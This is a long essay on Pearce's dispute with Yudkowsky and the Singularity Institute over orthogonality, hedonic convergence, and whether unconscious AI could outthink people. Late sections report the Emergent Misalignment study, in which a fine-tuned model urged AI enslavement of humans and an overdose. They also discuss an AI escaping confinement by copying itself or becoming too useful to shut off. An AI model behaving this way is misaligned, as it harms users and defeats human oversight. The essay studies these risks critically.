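- A superintelligence could have almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that a real one will have goals that are bad for humans.
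- Knowing how intelligent a mind is tells you almost nothing about its goals.

The critic thought that Bostrom and Armstrong had argued only for the claim about what is possible, but that their wording encouraged readers to believe the other claims too. The critic tried to test this with two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis meant that intelligence and goals had no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small and inconsistent to show how common the misunderstanding was.

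The critic is right that someone could consistently reject all seven of the claims that Armstrong says deniers of orthogonality must accept, and still expect most real superintelligences to have similar goals, much as most humans do. In one of the critic's scenarios, which is close to Pearce's view, complex behaviour turns out to require consciousness, and consciousness comes with a built-in drive towards happiness. The critic did not estimate how likely this was.

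This objection applies only partly to Armstrong's paper. Armstrong describes its practical lesson for AI designers as mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that warning requires only that bad goals be possible. When he announced the paper's publication in 2013, one reader who had been arguing with Pearce under the *Decision Theory FAQ* felt "dumb" for having argued less efficiently. The paper is a more orderly reply to the view that any sufficiently intelligent mind must be moral, but it doesn't address what evolved creatures would probably do if they could control their own pleasure.

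### Pearce's concession about paperclip maximizers

In another LessWrong thread, in 2013, Pearce suggested treating biological minds separately from paperclip maximizers. He thought there was a strong case that rational biological minds would get rid of suffering everywhere they could reach. He still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but agreed that if such a machine was feasible and even probable, the orthogonality thesis was "most likely true".

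This is a large concession, though a conditional one. Pearce and the institute still disagree about whether an unfeeling machine could become superintelligent, but no longer about what such a machine would want.

Pearce had meanwhile broadened his claim about biological minds. In 2012 he had suggested that creatures might each secure their own well-being, which they could do without caring about anyone else. Now he predicted that they would also end the suffering of others. A civilization could make all its members blissful and still keep factory farms, so he needed another reason to expect compassion.

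Pearce's reason was the expanding circle, the idea that moral concern has spread over time from family and tribe to strangers and other species. He said his case held unless this circle was likely to contract. A reader complained that this sounded like assuming the conclusion, since anyone who expects compassion to keep spreading already expects much of what he was trying to prove. Another commenter said it wasn't obvious that the circle was currently expanding.

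Pearce also assumed that superintelligent biological minds would have outgrown the self-centredness that helped their ancestors survive on the African savannah. The reader who had complained about his reasoning replied that Pearce would need to show why impartiality would be rewarded in future, and suspected that minds that favoured themselves would always be better at accumulating resources.

Suppose two civilizations start with equal wealth and would otherwise grow at the same rate, but one gives away a tenth of its wealth every generation to help creatures that can't repay it. After ten generations it has about 35% as much wealth as its rival (0.9¹⁰), and after fifty, about 0.5%. If the two compete, the generous civilization will probably lose.

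An impartial civilization could avoid this by gathering resources first and helping others later. Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as gathering resources. But many creatures would suffer while the altruists waited until it was safe to help, and if the competition never ended, that time might never come. Selection is therefore a serious problem for Pearce's prediction if a civilization always has rivals, but much less of one if it has none.

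Pearce didn't answer the point about resources directly. He replied that there was "no guarantee" that a greater ability to take other perspectives would lead people to act accordingly, though he presumed that more empathy made it more likely. He mentioned Steven Pinker's history of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which describes growing concern for animals. He acknowledged that this concern hadn't stopped factory farming from growing, and he suspected that meat grown from cells would make the difference.

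Pearce admitted that he was making many contestable assumptions. Science had exposed and partly corrected other human biases, and he was extrapolating from this to a mind that weighed every point of view impartially. He also warned of the dangers of apophatic theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. The warning applied to his own method, since he had described future minds largely by listing human faults they would lack.

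### Yudkowsky and the Superhappies

Yudkowsky's own experience counts against the idea that understanding bliss leads people to choose it. As a young reader of Pearce, he thought he had a duty to become as intelligent and happy as possible, as soon as possible. After he stopped believing that the universe contained a built-in scale of value, he asked himself whether he wanted to be extremely happy all the time, and decided that he didn't. He accepted that technology might make him that happy while leaving most of his personality intact, but saw no reason to use it that way if he didn't want to.

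Yudkowsky had set out his doubts in *Serious Stories*, an essay from January 2009. He began by observing that most great stories are full of pain, while stories in which everything goes right are almost unbearable to read, and he wondered whether a life like that would be unbearable too. He considered whether people might need striving rather than pain, and whether they could remove the part of themselves that finds untroubled happiness grating. Tragedy might seem deeper than joy only because human bodies make intense pain so easy to cause. Someone with no skill can do it in seconds, but nobody knows how to produce equally intense pleasure.

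Yudkowsky thought Pearce was "very probably right" that technology could abolish suffering. One worry was that people who never felt pain would find mild pleasures as unbearable as we find agony. Yudkowsky answered that he had never heard of this happening to people born unable to feel pain. He also guessed that an urge to avoid certain actions could protect the body as well as pain does.

He doubted whether people should take this step. He proposed instead a "path of courage", on which people would get rid of the kind of pain that destroys a mind and make themselves strong enough to bear the rest, such as broken legs and heartbreak. He feared that if people removed too much of human nature, what remained might collapse into something that only maximized pleasure.

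Yet Yudkowsky also described how the path of courage might lead to Pearce's world. Someone who grew up without cancer or slavery wouldn't feel that the world had already changed enough, and might want to get rid of heartbreak next. Eventually all negative feelings might seem as pointless as a hangover. Yudkowsky wondered whether he was simply afraid of so large a change, and ended by saying he didn't know.

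This is a better argument for convergence than the heroin comparison, because each generation only has to remove the worst of the suffering that remains, not choose permanent bliss. But the process could stop if a society decided that some sorrow was worth keeping and taught its children to agree.

Fun theory is Yudkowsky's broader work on what would make a future worth living in. According to *Fun theory*, a fulfilling life requires not only pleasure but also things such as learning, love and challenge. Someone who believed this and gained complete control over their own pleasure might not maximize it.

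Yudkowsky (2009) turned the disagreement into a science fiction story, *Three Worlds Collide*, in which a human starship meets two alien species. One of them, the Babyeaters, eats most of its children and thinks this is right. The Babyeaters send the humans arguments for doing the same, one of which is that it speeds up evolution and so ought to appeal to any species, but nobody on the ship is convinced. Yudkowsky said in his introduction that he wrote the story partly to illustrate points about metaethics, and this scene fits his view that no argument moves every possible mind.

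The Superhappies, whom Yudkowsky later connected with his own Pearcean past, are more advanced. They communicate by sharing thoughts during sex, and childbirth is their greatest pleasure. They also trade scientific knowledge and cross space looking for other minds, so they are not wireheads. Distressed by human suffering, they propose that people give up pain and embarrassment. In return, they would adopt some human interests, such as art and humour, and both species would adopt a harmless version of the Babyeaters' custom, eating babies that had never been conscious.

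Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the humans accept the change. In the other, which he called the True Ending, members of the crew blow up the star of an inhabited system to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. This kills most of the system's fifteen billion people but lets the rest of humanity keep the capacity to be unhappy.

Like Pearce's ideal beings, the Superhappies are brilliant, blissful and unable to ignore other creatures' pain. Their compassion also makes them dangerous to people who want to stay as they are. The story therefore accepts, at least for this species, that minds which share feelings will care about suffering, but it questions whether they would ask for consent. Pearce's remark about turning people into blissful angels suggests that they might not.

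Many readers sided with the aliens. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fiction wiki All The Tropes, lists a preference for the other ending as one of the most common reactions to the story. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, one reader thought the deal was absurdly one-sided because people care far more about their identity than about overall utility. Another proposed switching pain off by default and letting people switch it back on if they wanted. Yudkowsky remarked that the Superhappies were so nice that some of his readers agreed with them, and wondered how that would turn out in real life.

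People who comment on a science fiction story aren't a representative sample, and none of them had felt what the Superhappies feel. One reader of Yudkowsky's later exchange with Pearce thought this lack of experience mattered, and argued that the ship's pilot fails to understand that anyone who became superhappy would drop their old objections and want to rescue everyone else. That may be true, but approval after the change doesn't show that the change was good, because Yudkowsky's pill that makes a person enjoy murder would also remove their objections to murder.

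### Hedonic recalibration

Pearce replied to Yudkowsky that people could have most of the benefits without becoming Superhappies. Hedonic recalibration would raise a person's normal level of well-being while leaving "most if not all" of their values and preferences unchanged. They could even go on believing that some things are more important than happiness.

In the simplest case, recalibration adds the same amount, *c*, to how good every experience feels:

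new(x) = old(x) + c

The difference between any two experiences *x* and *y* stays the same, because *c* cancels out:

new(x) − new(y) = old(x) − old(y)

Suppose a good day's writing feels like +3 to a novelist and a bad review feels like −4. If she adds 10 to every feeling, they become 13 and 6. The bad review is now pleasant but still 7 points worse than the good day, so she has as much reason as before to improve her next book. Yudkowsky had made the same mathematical point in *Serious Stories*, noting that adding a trillion to the value of every outcome wouldn't change an ideal agent's choices. He also warned that human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, so recalibrating them may be harder than adding a constant.

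The formula does change the choice between being conscious and being unconscious. Death and dreamless sleep don't feel like anything, so they stay at 0. Someone whose life feels like −2 might prefer unconsciousness, but after recalibration the same life would feel like +8. Pearce would presumably count this as a benefit.

Recalibration addresses much of Yudkowsky's worry about a world without suffering. People could still strive, fail and be disappointed, so their lives wouldn't resemble a story in which nothing goes wrong. It helps less when people's preferences are about the feelings themselves. A widow may want to grieve at her husband's funeral, but recalibration would only make her feel slightly less wonderful than usual. She would have to give up her wish to grieve or keep some real sorrow.

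Yudkowsky agreed that recalibration didn't depend on Pearce's other theories. He said they both wanted a future civilization to contain "very smart beings who are pretty happy most of the time". As he saw it, they disagreed only about whether it was important for those beings to be extremely happy all the time. He also thought the conflict in his story had nothing to do with metaethics, which makes sense, because two people can share a theory of what "good" means and still want different lives.

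Their agreement also shows that convergence on happiness would be weak evidence of convergence on other goals. Heroin makes people's goals more alike, but anyone who cares about their present goals has a reason to refuse it. Recalibration removes most of that reason by leaving people's goals alone, so their goals remain as different as before. A butcher and a vegan who were both recalibrated would feel wonderful but still disagree about killing cows. Pearce may well be right that most evolved minds would choose to be happier if they could do so safely, but this would benefit them greatly without making them kinder to others.

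### Selection for intelligence itself

In April 2026 a writer called lumpenspace argued on LessWrong that advanced minds would converge on valuing intelligence for its own sake rather than bliss. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But lumpenspace, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, doubts that the maximizer's goal would survive competition. It would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do this extra work, so lumpenspace expects such minds to win.

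The essay's evidence comes partly from human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping radiation from the early universe. This is a good example of a motive that changes as a mind learns more. But human motives have developed in many directions, including monastic life and chess, so this history is weak support for the idea that everything leads to intelligence.

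lumpenspace says the hardest problem is a paperclip maximizer that destroys all its rivals early, because it would no longer face selection. lumpenspace answers that staying in control would still take constant, difficult thought. But a machine can think hard about security because it wants paperclips, just as people can study for an exam without loving the subject.

One LessWrong reader replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, and that of course competition favours some goals over others. Another pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace answered that ants don't compete with humans for control of the future and would lose if they did.

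The essay supports Pearce against anyone who thinks that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, but it doesn't support his prediction about bliss. lumpenspace rejects endless pleasure as an end state for the same reason as endless paperclips, because a mind that only repeats itself has stopped improving and better minds will overrun it. This counts against Wilczek's magic moments and utilitronium. It counts less against recalibrated minds, which would go on learning, but selection wouldn't favour them for being happy. If misery made a mind slightly more competitive, miserable minds would win. lumpenspace also thinks a real superintelligence might be completely indifferent to whether people survive, as the institute had feared.

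## Whether an unconscious machine could outthink conscious minds

Pearce agreed that orthogonality was probably true if an unfeeling superintelligence was possible. He doubted that one was possible, mainly because of a puzzle about how brains produce experience.

### The binding problem

When you watch a red ball roll across a table, separate groups of neurons respond to its colour, edges and motion. No single place in the brain collects the results, yet you see one ball. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Part of the problem is how the brain keeps track of information, such as which colour goes with which shape. Pearce cares more about why there is one experience instead of many, which he calls phenomenal binding. He points out that 1.3 billion Chinese people don't become a single giant mind however closely they are connected, and asks why billions of separate neurons should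 be any different.

Some rare disorders suggest that binding is useful. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion, which makes it hard to cross a road. Pearce concludes that unified experience is what lets animals act quickly when their surroundings change. But these patients have also lost the ability to combine information, and that loss alone might explain their difficulties. A robot can combine information by merging data from its cameras and touch sensors into one map, whether or not it experiences anything.

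Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, drew out Pearce's reasoning in four steps, and Pearce accepted the summary:

1. A person has a single, unified experience.
2. Experiences are identical with physical states.
3. So the physical state behind a unified experience must itself be unified, and not a collection of separate parts.
4. Only a quantum-coherent state is unified in this way.

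In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a single state that combines several possibilities. The state is coherent while those possibilities can still interfere with each other. Engineers design a computer's bits to avoid this, because a program runs only if each bit is definitely 0 or definitely 1. Pearce thinks the separateness of the bits, which makes digital computing work, also prevents a digital computer from having a mind. He thinks that even if every bit had a tiny experience of its own, the computer would contain only billions of unconnected experiences, and more complex code or a faster processor wouldn't join them up.

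The last step is the weakest. When Vinding asked why synchronized electromagnetic fields couldn't unify a mind, Pearce replied that he had no idea how to derive a unified mind from anything that behaves classically, meaning without quantum effects. That is a reason to look for a new explanation, but not evidence that the explanation is quantum. As Vinding noted, someone could accept the first three steps, leave the last open, and still doubt that present-day computers have minds.

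### Tegmark's objection

In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum coherence could survive in the brain. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, a process called decoherence, and this happens quickly in the brain because it is warm and crowded with moving molecules. Tegmark estimated that the relevant states would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse takes about 10⁻³ seconds, ten billion times as long as the longest-lived of these states. Tegmark concluded that the states were far too brief to play any part in thinking.

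Pearce accepts that coherence is brief. He compares the mind to a film, which looks continuous at 30 frames per second although every frame is still. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) suggests that the brain runs at about 10¹³ frames per second, each a separate coherent state. Signals from the eyes travel much too slowly to be part of any one frame, so he proposes that they select which frames occur. In dreams this selection is mostly absent.

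The comparison with film is incomplete, because a film looks continuous only to a viewer whose nervous system blends the frames, and the brain Pearce describes has no separate viewer. It is also hard to see how one coherent state could form in time across the brain areas that handle colour and motion, which are centimetres apart, when light travels only 0.03 millimetres in 10⁻¹³ seconds. Pearce answers that superpositions of distant neurons must exist if quantum mechanics applies everywhere, and that the open question is whether evolution has made use of them. He admits that he hasn't derived any actual experience from them.

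Pearce wrote in 2012 that "this is not a mainstream view", and that most AI researchers would find it idiosyncratic at best. But unlike many ideas about consciousness, it makes a prediction. If scientists could detect quantum interference in a living brain over short enough times, he expects they would find states that match the structure of what the person is experiencing, while his critics expect noise. Nobody yet has instruments sensitive enough to settle it.

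A negative result would weaken Pearce's case against digital minds as well as his theory of the brain. Because people have unified experiences, he would have to give up one of the four steps, and he might then have no reason to think that separate bits can't support a mind.

### What Pearce expected digital computers to find hard

Even if the quantum conjecture is right, it shows only that digital computers lack unified experience. To cast doubt on the institute's scenario, Pearce also needed to show that a machine without such experience couldn't do what a dangerous AI would have to do. His 2012 chapter makes several claims about this that people can check:

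- Digital computers would struggle to act in real time in open, unpredictable surroundings, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. He contrasted AlphaDog, a clumsy four-legged robot, with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed.
- They would struggle to read minds, including the intentions behind what people say.
- A rogue AI would therefore be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning us.
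- They couldn't investigate consciousness, or understand how people think and talk about it.

Pearce was less confident about these claims than the list suggests. He advised staying agnostic about both mind-reading and the modelling of surroundings in most open settings. He also warned that humans might use narrow AI to manipulate each other. His arguments would be weaker if his expectations proved wrong, but he didn't make a firm forecast.

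One of those arguments was that telling people a prediction about themselves can make it false. If a machine tells Fred that he will take the bus, Fred can decide to walk. But conscious forecasters have the same difficulty, and a machine could keep its predictions to itself.

The institute's side didn't think a machine needed consciousness to outthink conscious minds. Arbital treats how many paperclips a plan would produce as an ordinary factual question, and how people will react to the plan is also a factual question. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) also separates intelligence from consciousness, and says consciousness isn't primarily about what a system does.

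In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce replied that consciousness must affect behaviour, because otherwise nobody would be able to talk about it. This is a good reason to think that consciousness affects what people do, but it doesn't follow that a machine couldn't get the same results in another way. Pearce (2026) gave an example himself in his social media posts. Someone with a binding disorder is at a disadvantage at chess against a healthy player, but Stockfish, a chess program that he thinks experiences nothing, beats them both.

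### How the predictions have fared

#### Acting in the world

Driverless cars are a direct test of real-time action, because the computer has to respond to other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians as they move. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles on public roads. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. They drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, but city traffic there is still unpredictable and changes quickly.

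*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a drone called Swift and three human champions on an indoor course. Swift used an on-board camera, motion sensor and computer, and won 15 of the 25 races. It had trained in a simulation of that course, so the races tested its speed more than its ability to cope with the unexpected.

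Pearce claimed that digital computers would soon fail in open settings because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. This has proved wrong. The systems that navigate city streets and a race course learn which possibilities are worth considering, so they don't have to search them all. But both settings are much more orderly than a meadow, and neither result shows that a robot can match a bumblebee's all-round ability in the wild.

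#### Reading minds

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested the ability to follow nested thoughts, one of Pearce's criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote new short stories and asked people and language models about what the characters thought other characters thought, up to six levels deep. GPT-4 performed about as well as adults overall and better at the sixth level.

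*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at spotting hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but worse at recognizing when someone had been tactless by accident. Follow-up questions suggested that it could work out what the speaker probably didn't know but tended not to give a definite answer without proof.

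These tests use written stories, and a model that answers them correctly might not be able to apply the same skill in a conversation. Studies of persuasion are a better guide to conversational ability. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts it did about as well as people, and the human debaters did no better when they were given the same kind of information.

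Pearce was therefore wrong to expect digital computers to do badly at predicting and influencing people. All these studies used models now well out of date, so they probably understate what machines can do. None of them tested whether a machine knows what another person's experience is like, the kind of mind-reading his argument for benevolence depends on.

#### Human cunning

Humans' evolved skill at social manipulation did not give them an advantage over Cicero, a program that a team at Meta entered in an anonymous online Diplomacy league in 2022. Players win this board game by negotiating privately, forming alliances and sometimes betraying their allies. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

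In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and people outwitted it. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Later models are much more capable, but people still find ways to trick AI systems into breaking their rules.

Neither case shows what would happen if a machine much cleverer than people tried to take control from them. Pearce's claim about a rogue superintelligence is untested, and testing it would be dangerous. But it rested largely on the idea that machines are poor at reading minds, so it has lost most of its support.

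#### Understanding consciousness

In 2012 Pearce saw no evidence that digital computers could understand how people talk about consciousness, or that anyone could ever program them to. Language models now discuss it at length, which Pearce attributes to their having learned from writing by conscious people. Yet in 2026 he wrote that Claude "groks" the binding problem, while Tegmark and Bostrom don't "get" it. He presumably means that Claude can explain the problem correctly without experiencing anything. If so, he has accepted that a machine without experience can reason well about experience, which is much of what he had doubted.

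Pearce's claim that an unconscious machine can't explore new kinds of experience for itself still holds. It follows from the assumption that the machine has no experiences, so no test of the machine's abilities would count against it.

All this evidence comes from digital computers, and nobody can prove that they are unconscious. *AI and Consciousness* describes how much experts disagree. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of a conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, and a team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers found no obvious technical barrier to building one. But if today's systems are conscious, Pearce was wrong in 2012 to say that classical computers can't have minds, and if they aren't, machines without minds can do much of what he thought required one.

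### A model that became harmful after further training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how easily training can change a capable model's behaviour. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI.

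The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. In another version of the training, users asked for the same flawed code for a class on computer security, and the resulting model gave almost no harmful answers.

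This supports the institute's practical worry. The researchers trained the model to do one narrow bad thing, without giving it a goal of harming people, and it became worse in ways that the examples never mentioned. GPT-4o had learned a great deal about overdoses and why people want to avoid them, but this knowledge didn't prevent the change. The evidence is limited because the model only produced text, and most of its answers were still harmless. An AI with a fixed harmful goal would be much more dangerous.

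The experiment can't refute Pearce's view that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent. He would say that GPT-4o has no unified experience, so it never felt anyone's pain and had no reason to care. His 2012 chapter allows for unconscious machines that treat people well or badly, so his view gives no assurance that the kind of AI companies are building will treat people well.

### Pearce's later position

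Pearce discusses the institute by name in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. The book came out in 2020, but he dates the online text to 2012 and last updated it in 2026, so it is hard to tell how old each claim is. He says the institute holds that value judgements are neither true nor false, and that the orthogonality thesis follows from this view. Both claims are mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks that moral statements are true or false, and Bostrom designed the thesis to hold even if there are moral facts.

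Pearce has stronger objections to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan to give an AI the values people would have if they knew more. He asks whether anyone could define it more precisely than Rousseau defined the "general will". Even if most people endorsed the plan, they would disagree about what it meant, and someone would need another procedure to settle the disagreement. If people ultimately want pleasure, an AI that extrapolated their wishes might turn people into utilitronium. Pearce recommends hedonic recalibration instead of the plan or alongside it, but admits that society probably couldn't do either in time if an intelligence explosion were close.

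The chapter also has a parable about an AI trying to escape from the computer that contains it. In it, we discover that we are living in a simulation. To escape, we would have to understand the minds of the beings who built it, get past their safeguards, and persuade them to make copies of us in their world. Pearce compares this to the zombies in a video game persuading you to build real zombies. He adds that anyone could switch off the computer. To prevent that, the AI would have to watch everyone and persuade them in real time to protect its power supply. Pearce thinks it couldn't rely on predicting what people would do, because that is "computationally intractable".

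The parable makes escape look harder than it is. We know nothing about the builders of our supposed simulation, whereas language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Companies have also connected AI systems to the internet and let them run programs, so many of these systems are not confined. A machine could copy itself to other computers, or be useful enough that people didn't want to switch it off, without having to predict everybody's actions.

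By the 2021 interview, Pearce was willing to consider other kinds of artificial mind. He told Vinding that networks grown from living neurons could suffer. He thought that a quantum computer might have unified experiences, but saw no more reason to expect it to feel pleasure or pain than to taste garlic. His argument about empathy assumes a mind that finds pain unbearable, but by his own account a machine could have a conscious, unified mind and still be indifferent to suffering.

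In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, a set of slides from 2024, Pearce made unconscious AI part of his ideal, alongside brain implants and genetically rewritten biological minds. He defined this "zombie" superintelligence as software that far surpasses all humans at most or all intellectual tasks, and he expected AI to overtake people soon in speed, memory and capacity to learn. This is much closer to the machine that worried the institute than anything he had thought likely in 2012.

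In a 2025 post on his website, HedWeb, Pearce considered whether animals might be suffering on other planets. He thought biological humans would almost certainly never reach them, so only digital AI could conceivably help. He still held that such an AI would have no mind, though he added that he might be "catastrophically wrong". If he was right, the rescue would depend on a machine that felt no compassion and had to get its goals from elsewhere.

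Pearce wrote in 2026 that the rise of transformers, the design behind modern language models, had "completely blindsided" him. He said that unconscious AI now outperformed people in most cognitive domains, and that he was very cautious about setting an upper limit to its intelligence. In an updated edition of Pearce's 2012 essay on HedWeb (2026), the AI model Claude called this kind of AI the biggest philosophical challenge to the essay's thesis since 2012.

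Pearce has not changed his mind about consciousness. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (2026), a talk to a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, he said that people were creating "alien intelligences" but "not alien minds". He asked his audience to believe him only if experiments confirmed his quantum conjecture. When Elon Musk predicted that AI would soon beat people in every field, Pearce disagreed, arguing that digital machines could never explore the billions of undiscovered kinds of experience.

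Pearce now also hopes that AI will speed up his project of abolishing suffering. He had expected it to take centuries, but in 2026 he thought AI might make it technically possible within this century, for example by designing combinations of genes that keep people happy. He wrote that AI could help to eliminate pain "only with the right utility function", which is close to what the institute had been saying since before the debate began. He also asked how likely it was that an AI told to end suffering would end sentient life instead. Muehlhauser and Helm had warned in 2012 of a similar outcome from a machine told to minimize human suffering.
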